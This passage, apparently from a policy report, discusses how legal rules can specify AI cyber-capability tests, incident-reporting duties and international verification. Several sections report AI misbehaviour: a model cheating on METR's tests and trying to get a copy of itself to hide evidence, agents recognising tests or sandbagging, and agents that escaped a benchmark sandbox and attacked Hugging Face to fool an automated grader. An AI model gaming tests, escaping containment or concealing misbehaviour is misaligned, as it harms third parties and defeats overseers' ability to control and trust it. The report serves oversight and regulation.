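Published results also show small differences of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs. UK AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the expert capture-the-flag challenges, the institute first gave Mythos' score as 73%, but the later comparison that Digital Watch reported gave it as 68.6%, so Mythos would have passed a 70% threshold on the first figure and failed it on the second.

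Drafters should also consider whether a 50% limit is too high, because an attacker can try again after a failure. A model that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs of a test, but someone with the money for a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

### Whether laboratories agree

A result that only one laboratory can produce is weak evidence in court and weaker still as a basis for an agreement between states. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has examined this problem. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*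 reports that members confirmed the new name and a changed mandate after a meeting in San Diego.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran its first joint exercise that autumn. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on public benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the US institute measured 96.4%, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. After sharing their code and reading through the model's answers together, they traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. The initial results differed even though the test was simple, the model was openly available and the experts had been meeting every week.

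A second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer. For this benchmark, the institutes deliberately wrote their own instructions for the model.

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed instructions; model reasons step by step | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions; four worked examples | 77.5 |
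| United Kingdom | Basic instructions; no examples | 73.3 |

If a law had set its limit at 80, the model would have been over it in Washington and under it in London and Singapore. The results differed because the institutes had chosen to put different amounts of effort into the test, not because any of them had made an error. A law that names only the benchmark leaves the amount of effort up to whoever runs the test.

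The second exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025), led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, tested models in different languages and compared AI graders with human ones. The third, in July 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third exercise's two strands, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

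In the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless requests that involved a file or web page with a hidden instruction to steal data. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the smaller in about 23%. These figures come from a single run per model and language, and the participants treat them as rough indications.

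Grading the agents was itself a problem. Two other AI models and human annotators judged from the same records whether each agent had behaved safely. The AI judges disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases and were usually more lenient. In one task, the AI judges classed a user's request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. When an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, humans marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

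Seah and colleagues report that humans also disagreed with one another. No statistical method can determine whether it is safe for an agent to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, but a law that counts "unsafe actions" needs an answer before testing starts.

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models on two public benchmarks, with ten attempts per task. The models ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores. A developer who wanted a low score in order to pass a capability test would have no reason to report such faults.

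The exercises are weaker evidence of agreement between laboratories than their size suggests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed every member's documented role and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya designed new fraud tasks for the third exercise and annotated results, but the records show no Kenyan institute running a model. In the fraud strand, Singapore ran the main tests and gave the outputs to the others to grade. This checked whether countries grade alike, but not whether they would have got the same outputs by running the tests themselves. The United States, home to many of the leading developers, took no part in the third exercise.

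### How hard the testers must try

Testers use elicitation to bring out a model's full ability, for example by rewriting instructions, supplying tools or allowing more computation. If they do too little of it, a dangerous model can look harmless.

UK AISI sets different token limits for different tests. It allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow cyber tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what current models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can manage. For the simulated networks it allows 100 million tokens, and it expects that scores would still rise with more.

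A token budget large enough to test one generation of models can be too small for the next. In the third joint exercise, doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. A regulator that had written 2.5 million into law on that evidence would now be underestimating every leading model. A better rule would require testers to increase the budget until scores stop rising or the budget matches what a realistic attacker could use.

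The EU has a rule of the second type. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers, but it doesn't quantify those abilities. A separate provision on protecting models from theft describes an attacker as about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Suppose a regulator used that description for testing. At €10 per million tokens, a full run on the simulated network would cost €1,000, so the attacker could afford hundreds of runs, and a test with only ten would fall far short of matching the attacker.

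Testers can also go wrong by repeatedly adjusting their instructions while looking at the final test questions. The instructions then suit those questions and little else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends that evaluators look at a handful of tasks to get started, use 70–80% for tuning and keep 20–30% untouched for the final score.

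That advice is hard to follow for long tasks, where it would matter most. The UK institute's narrow suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so holding back 20–30% would reserve only one or two for the final score. Mythos completed all six every time, even with the token cap. Somebody has to pay experts to write more long tasks and to time other experts doing them, and a company whose release depends on the result would have a conflict of interest in funding that work.

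### When the model cheats

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures their 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

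METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. Suppose a law required special permission to release any model with a horizon above 40 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Best estimate | 95% interval | Decision on the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Release |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Permission needed |
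| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Permission needed |

The same model, with the same recorded behaviour, falls above or below the threshold depending on which of the three figures is used. METR does not consider any of them robust. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

The burden of proof would then decide the case. With the cheating attempts discarded, a regulator that had to prove a horizon above 40 hours would fail, because 13 hours is also plausible, and a developer that had to prove a horizon below 40 hours would fail too. Under METR's standard method, the developer would barely succeed, because the interval's upper end is exactly 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gives the regulator its strongest figure, but that figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

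The right way to score cheating depends on what the law is for. A rule about how much useful software work a model can do should count cheating as failure, because no employer wants a program that passes its tests without working. The answer is less obvious for the example rule, which concerns offensive cyber capability. A model that slips code past a barrier to read hidden files has shown some of the skill that the rule is about, so counting this as an ordinary failure would understate the model's danger.

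Testers could report cheating separately, fix the weakness that allowed it and run the task again, while keeping the original attempt as evidence of what the model can do. The rule has to specify this method in advance, because if the parties choose a method after seeing the results, each will choose the one that favors its own side. METR believes the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the published procedure should include that wording too.

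METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Expert judgement of this kind may well be correct, but a court would have to weigh it as testimony. OpenAI would also have had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

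### When the model knows it is a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently. It might refuse a harmful request that it would carry out for a real user, or it might deliberately do badly on a task to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Seah and colleagues saw signs in the third joint exercise that agents recognised they were being tested. One agent was told to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number. It went ahead, then remarked that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In English, the annotators found at least two such cases for the larger model and five for the smaller, out of 156 tasks each. Here the recognition seems to have made the agents less careful, so the test may have overstated the danger. Unrealistic tools explained many of the cases, but in some the agents seem to have recognised the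 test without such clues.

These counts record only what a model writes down. The Network's guide warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring such unstated awareness is still an open research problem. Since nobody could certify "no evaluation awareness", a rule can't require it, but it can require testers to report every visible instance and to compare the model's behaviour in tests and in real use.

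METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught these incidents, but worried that later models showing far fewer might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator that rewards low counts of bad behaviour would push developers towards such models. METR adds that ordinary testing before release cannot determine whether a model has learned to avoid detection, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

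### From a company's threshold to a legal duty

Most testing duties began as company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The EU's code turns such policies into commitments that a regulator can inspect. For each major danger, including cyber offence, a company that signs must define measurable levels of capability, with at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must explain how it will use these levels to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that its testers failed to bring out the model's full ability.

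The code also requires tests to have internal validity (accurate results within the test setting) and external validity (results that are a fair guide to behaviour outside it), and to be reproducible by others. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and calls for independent external testers alongside the company's own.

A company is exempt from bringing in external testers if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the model's scores must be equal or lower "within a negligible margin of error". With ten runs per model, the margin is so large that 6 successes in 10 are statistically hard to tell from 3 in 10. A company could use this to ask for the exemption. The regulator should answer that a margin this large is not negligible, and ask for more runs.

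The code's central requirement is that evaluations be "at least state-of-the-art". Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, going beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers of these models accept among themselves. So the company is the first to decide whether a method meets the standard. It must record why it chose the method, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see that record. If the two disagree and the Commission takes action, the EU's courts make the final decision.

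Tying the duty to the forefront of research gives researchers unusual influence. If a laboratory publishes a better way of drawing out a model's cyber skills in March, every signatory may have to do more in April, without any vote. The duty is also hard to enforce, because a company can find an expert who disagrees about where the forefront is. The independent experts who chaired the drafting recognised part of the problem and asked the European Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to issue guidance in between. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

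### What the standards bodies have delivered

Technical standards would normally fill this gap. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. But standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

As of late 2026, only guidance exists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has produced a document on automated evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, and the Network based its own guide on it in July 2026. The guide is useful on elicitation, keeping full records and reporting uncertainty. It tells evaluators to scan transcripts for cheating and to check AI graders against human ones.

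However, it covers only tests that a computer can grade and that somebody else has already designed. It leaves out red-teaming, agents that carry out long tasks, tests of a model's tendencies, and the interpretation of results. The example rule needs nearly all of those, since a simulated attack on a network is a long task for an agent and a regulator has to interpret the result. Evaluators can find advice on some of these elsewhere, but not yet in a form that ten governments have agreed on.

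### Writing the test into the example rule

A regulator can write a defensible test without waiting for a harmonised standard if it publishes the whole procedure before testing begins. For the example rule, the procedure might use several simulated networks with active defenders. It would fix the tools, the wording of the instructions, the token budget and how cheating is treated. The law should contain only the limit, the burden of proof and the power to update the procedure, because a parliament can't revise token budgets every few months.

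Suppose the limit is a 10% success rate, and the developer has to show with 95% confidence that its model is below it. Twenty-nine runs without a success would be enough. With one success, the developer would need 46 runs in total. The test is strict because a model that truly succeeds 3% of the time has about a 59% chance of at least one success in 29 runs. The regulator should therefore treat an early success as a reason for more runs, not grounds for a ban. It also has to fix the maximum number of runs and the stopping rule in advance, or developers will keep testing until they pass by luck.

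When a result falls near the limit, a second laboratory should repeat the test using only the written procedure. If it gets a different result, the procedure has left something out, and the regulator learns this before a case reaches court. Governments could also repeat each other's tests this way to decide whether to accept the results. They would have to run the models themselves, which many members of the Network have not yet done in its joint exercises.

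Some failures of a test will show up early. When several models complete every task, the test can no longer distinguish between them, as has already happened with the UK institute's longest tasks. When developers regularly report lower scores than outside testers get on the same model, the developers are probably not trying hard enough to get the model to succeed. The worst sign is a serious attack carried out with a model that passed. Investigators can trace such an attack to a flaw in the test only if someone kept the full records of the test runs.

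## Writing laws that produce evidence for research

Developers hold nearly all the records needed for such an investigation. Outside researchers often have only black-box access to released models, and they generally cannot study models kept for internal use, logs of what agents did during tests, training details, or internal incident reports. Legislators can change this with evidence-seeking rules, which are legal duties meant mainly to produce information. Drafters have to decide what companies must record, who receives the records, and whether researchers may use them. Existing laws mostly neglect this last point.

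### What outsiders saw of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 outsiders did get records of this kind, because OpenAI agreed to share them. The company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of capture-the-flag challenges in which an agent must reach hidden text, or the flag, through one specified flaw in a program. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, mostly between 11 and 13 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask about OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly the next day.

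OpenAI then let in three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's premises, took no payment and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions with their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

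These records corrected the public account of why the attack happened. OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Their chains of thought show that they expected the scoring system to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so submitting the generated flags would have worked.

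The agents' motive affects how tests should be designed. If the agents had wanted the answers, protecting the answers better might have been enough. Agents trying to fool a grader require a different remedy, starting with changes to the tasks themselves, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The investigators also counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, and found that in about 7% of the transcripts agents had disguised commands as other commands, in small trials.

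METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions but left out some that other laboratories would most like answered, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

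OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it limited the investigators to thirty raw excerpts from chains of thought. They had no access to the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The three investigators could not read that much text in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although the same model had taken part in the attack. One of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents doing the analysis described an openly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

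On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that a report over which OpenAI had such control should not be called independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved incomplete. The third visit mattered more than the second because it gave them 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the message board, whereas they had started with about 285 that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. More worryingly, METR admits that knowing the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again affected the investigators' judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal right of access would remove most of that pressure.

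### Whether any law would have required the access

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. METR's (2026) comparison of the main laws lists the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most involve death, injury or a catastrophe, none of which the breach caused. The exception is an incident in which a model deceptively subverts its developer's controls. This might describe agents that disguised their commands, although they seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff.

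If it did fit, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report it, until 4 August. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours, which would have run out on 23 July. OpenAI went public on 21 July, before either deadline. Neither law gives researchers a right to the transcripts.

The European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, about two weeks after the breach came to light. It could now ask OpenAI for documents about GPT-5.6 Sol. Its legal basis for requesting documents about the prototype would be weaker, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The EU's voluntary code comes closest to providing the access METR had, as it allows for outside testers who may see chains of thought and versions of a model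 with few safeguards. But this access is for evaluating models, and the code has no comparable provision for giving researchers an incident's records.

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and developers will have to give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials. But the audit only checks whether the company followed its own published procedures. An auditor might ask for containment records if the company had promised containment, but is not required to investigate why hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack.

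None of these laws would have required OpenAI to show independent researchers what it showed METR and Redwood. A court or a legislative committee might obtain the same records for its own proceedings, but that would do little to help a laboratory trying to prevent the next case.

### What the current duties yield

| Duty | Data | Who receives it | Can researchers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, California and New York | Account of a critical safety incident | A state office | Not the reports; California will publish anonymised totals |
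| Internal-use summaries, California | Catastrophic risk from a company's own use of its models | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports, US states | Company's methods and summarised test results | The public | Yes |
| Model and incident reports, EU code | Design, capabilities, case for accepting the risk; causes of incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Only summaries of model reports, where the code requires them |
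| External testing, EU code | Model behaviour, possibly with chains of thought | Testers the company engages | Only those testers, on agreed terms |
| Annual audit, Illinois from 2028 | Whether the company followed its procedures | Company; state gets a redacted copy | Yes, in redacted form |
| Whistleblower protection, California | Evidence of serious danger or lawbreaking | Authorities and responsible managers | No direct route |

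The most revealing data go to governments. In California, researchers can read the transparency reports, which summarise a model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. But they can't read the summaries that large developers file every three months on the risks of using models internally. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state to confine these to staff with "a specific need to know". This is reasonable because a description of an unfixed weakness would help attackers, but it also prevents researchers from reading the part of the record that covers internal models, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face case. The anonymised totals, due each year from 2027, will show how many incidents there were but little about their causes.

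California's whistleblower rules have a similar gap, because they give nobody special protection for sending a dataset to a university. CalMatters (2025) describes the protected group as employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take concerns about catastrophic risk to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Other employees are protected when they report that the company has broken the law. One Illinois provision is broader because it names no permitted recipient, so it may cover disclosure to the press or the public.

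The Commission can compel more than the states can. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can be fined for refusing an information request, whatever the request would have revealed. The Commission sent information requests later in August. The AI Office must keep the replies confidential, but the AI Act lets the scientific panel ask the Commission to obtain information that the panel needs for its work. Panel members must keep what they learn confidential, so they can warn the Commission about a danger but cannot publish the data that convinced them.

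The White House Accord, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have signed, is voluntary. According to CNA, the companies met administration officials on 3 December 2026 and agreed that by the end of the month they would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. Such controls might have caught the July attack earlier. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. But the companies have not committed to giving the auditor's findings to researchers, and a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty.

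### The dispute over acting before the evidence is complete

These duties all impose costs, and experts still disagree about how dangerous the models are. Some politicians and researchers want the evidence first. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants lawmakers to leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, argue that we have no past data for calibrating estimates of catastrophic risk from highly general AI.

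Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors make the most careful version of this argument in a 2024 article. They want scientific understanding to inform policy, and they want a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. That standard is reasonable for a rule that is costly and hard to reverse, because a ban aimed at the wrong danger would hold back useful products without protecting anyone.

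Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased by who produces it. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem and never published a report on the causes. Companies also fund and employ many of the academics who study AI. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, so researchers study them less. A record of safe operation can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

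They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by demanding more proof, and that five of the 2024 article's authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article sceptically, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

The better argument depends on the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule. But weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because a duty to document and report produces the missing evidence.

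Casper and colleagues' 15 objectives are all process rules. Governments would create institutes to study AI risk. Developers would register frontier models and document each model's basic specification, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans for reducing risk, monitoring after release, security, use of computing power and shutdown procedures. The authorities would get full copies of these documents and the public would get redacted ones, and courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. The remaining objectives are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues then checked seven jurisdictions against the list as of February 2025.

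| Jurisdiction | Objectives met | Partly met |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 |
| China | 3 | 6, and 1 more proposed |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 0, and 2 proposed |
| Brazil | 0, and 3 proposed | 0, and 3 proposed |

The only objective that Canada, the UK and the US met was having an AI safety institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare documentation. The table's row for the US now understates US regulation, because three states have passed laws on incident reports, published risk assessments and whistleblowers. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

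Casper and colleagues think a badly aimed process rule does almost no harm beyond some unnecessary paperwork. That is convincing for registration but less so for independent testing, which can delay a release by weeks and gives more people access to a valuable model. They answer that the leading developers had already promised to take the most burdensome measures on their list. They also address the objection that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules later, replying that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers.

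The example rule is mostly a process rule by their definition, because it requires a test before wide deployment but doesn't say what must happen after a bad result. Adding a ban on models that exceed a given success rate would make the rule substantive, and a developer could then fairly demand stronger evidence that the limit was set at the right level.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the two sides have in common. Newsom commissioned it around the time of his veto, and it shares several authors with the 2024 article. It counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside past harms. It recommends "evidence-generating policy" under the motto "trust but verify". This means public disclosure, whistleblower protection, legal safe harbours for outside testers who probe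 models in good faith, and a system for reporting harm after release. The report takes no position on any particular bill.

The legislature cited the report in the findings of SB 53, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft of the bill that would have required yearly third-party audits, in line with the report's advice, after a delay to let a profession of AI auditors develop. The final law does not require these audits. The two camps therefore disagree less about whether companies should disclose information than about how far outsiders may check it.

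### What regulators hear without such duties

American agencies already collect evidence by inviting public comments on proposed rules. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After removing short, duplicate and unreadable comments, they used an AI model to help extract and classify the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

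Tran and colleagues found that businesses' comments contained less technical material than those of other commenters, which is evidence against the idea that companies are swamping regulators with it. At equal length, comments from trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, though when they did, 64% of the research they cited had not been peer-reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Across all commenters, 42% of citations to research were to papers not yet peer-reviewed.

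This is evidence against one version of the claim that industry captures regulators through information. It does not refute Casper and colleagues' main point, because counting citations cannot show what a company knows and leaves out. A university can cite every published paper on agents escaping from tests and still have no access to OpenAI's logs. Citations are also a poor measure of influence, and businesses can influence regulators in other ways, such as lobbying. An agency that relies on comments will learn more about the published literature than about what happens inside companies.

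### Where evidence laws fail

A duty to report achieves little if nobody studies the reports. The AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 in compliance and 38 in safety, a Commission official told Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. One person working full-time would need about seven months to read the 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face case at a minute each, not counting the transcripts. METR and Redwood managed in six days using roughly $400,000 worth of AI analysis, which OpenAI provided free. A regulator needs its own computing budget, and preferably models from a developer it isn't investigating.

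Researchers could do some of this work if the law allowed it. A regulator could keep incident records in a secure facility, admit vetted researchers who agree not to copy them, and publish the findings after checking for dangerous details. Companies would have to report the same facts about each incident in a common format, or nobody could tell whether two companies had seen the same problem. The law should also specify how companies select the records they hand over. Requiring transcripts from "all agents that used the message board" leaves a company much less discretion than requiring "all relevant transcripts".

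Audits also fail when the company picks the auditor. Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and from tying their fee to the result. But the developer still hires the auditor every year, so an auditor who wants the work again has a reason to be lenient. METR felt similar pressure even though it wasn't paid. The state could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers, much as it will charge large developers for the cost of administering the law.

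The hardest problem is that disclosure duties can discourage companies from looking for incidents and dangers. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers that could later come up in court. The promises in a company's safety framework are also legally binding, and California can fine the company up to $1 million per violation, so its lawyers have a reason to make those promises vague.

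Casper and colleagues propose making the documentation itself compulsory, so that a company commits an offence by staying silent. That helps only if the law also says what companies must monitor. The law should treat a company more leniently for promptly reporting a problem than for failing to detect one that ordinary monitoring would have caught. It should also cover near misses, because researchers can learn a lot from them and they cause no damage that would otherwise force companies to disclose them.

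A suitable clause for the example rule might read: *A developer must monitor its cyber tests and keep complete records of them, including chains of thought, for five years. It must report within 72 hours any case in which a model acts outside the limits of a test. After a serious case, it must open the records to investigators whom the regulator appoints.* The clause covers internal models as well as those awaiting release, because the rest of the rule applies only once a model is widely deployed.

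The regulator can check whether the clause is working by comparing reports with what outsiders find. If companies such as Hugging Face keep detecting attacks before the responsible developer does, monitoring is too weak. If no published research draws on the reports developers file, the state is collecting evidence that researchers cannot use.

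## Building the means to check an agreement between states

A regulator can order a company in its own country to open its records, but not one abroad. If the United States and China both adopted the example rule, each would have to take the other's word that its companies were following it. To verify compliance, negotiators must break the rule into checkable claims, find out what evidence exists to check each one, agree on who may see that evidence, and decide how certain they need to be.

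### The claims inside the rule

For any one model, the rule contains four claims:

- Qualified testers ran the agreed cyber test on a model with a particular fingerprint.
- The model that answers users in the developer's declared data centres has the same fingerprint.
- The chips in those data centres are not also serving an untested frontier model.
- No undeclared data centre is serving one.

The fingerprint would be a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from the model's file. Changing one parameter of the model changes the string, and nobody can reconstruct the model from it. A developer can give a foreign government the hash on the day of the test. Months later, the developer can show that it is still running the same file without handing the file over. Specialists call this a cryptographic commitment.

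The four claims follow a division in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. The paper separates checking declared uses of computing power from searching for undeclared ones. Very different parties hold the evidence for the two tasks.

| Claim | Evidence it leaves | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
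| Testers examined this model | Test records and the model file | Testers and developer |
| Declared sites serve this model | Data passing in and out of the servers | Developer or cloud company |
| The same chips serve no untested model | Chip counts, power use, logs of every job | Cloud company |
| No hidden site exists | Chip sales, electricity use, satellite images, people who know | Chip makers, power companies, intelligence agencies, insiders |

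A model's hash changes whenever its developer fixes a small fault or compresses the model to run more cheaply, and the new hash does not show whether the change was trivial. The agreement would therefore need a register of permitted variants. The hash also leaves out the tools and instructions around the model, which affect how well it can attack software. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of one possible design, would have developers register that surrounding software too.

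### What each side wants to hide

Evidence that a state is complying with an agreement usually reveals other information too. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. To confirm what a data centre is doing, a foreign monitor might ask how many chips it has, how they are connected and what they are running. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that the answers would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. A rival could store the data and analyse it again later with better AI.

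Inspectors also have secrets to protect. A good cyber test may contain unpublished software flaws, and a developer that sees the tasks in advance can train its model to do badly on them.

The example rule makes this problem smaller because it doesn't say what must follow a bad result. A foreign government needs to know only that the test took place and which model it covered, not the score.

Negotiators can also limit who sees the underlying data. Human inspectors can follow up on anything odd, but they remember what they see. A computer program can do the checking instead and report only "pass", "fail" or "unclear". Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, favours programs because both sides can read the code beforehand and confirm that it neither keeps nor sends anything else. Alternatively, the company can hand over hashes now and open the data later, when it is less sensitive. But if the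 checks come three months late, an untested model can serve users for three months before anyone finds out.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

A developer can produce records to prove that it runs a tested model, but no record can prove that a country has no secret data centre. The country can only provide enough evidence about everything else to make a secret one unlikely.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI cannot do without it. Chips are also physical objects that people can count, unlike data or algorithms. If verifiers know how many chips a country has, each chip they account for leaves one fewer that the country could use to cheat.

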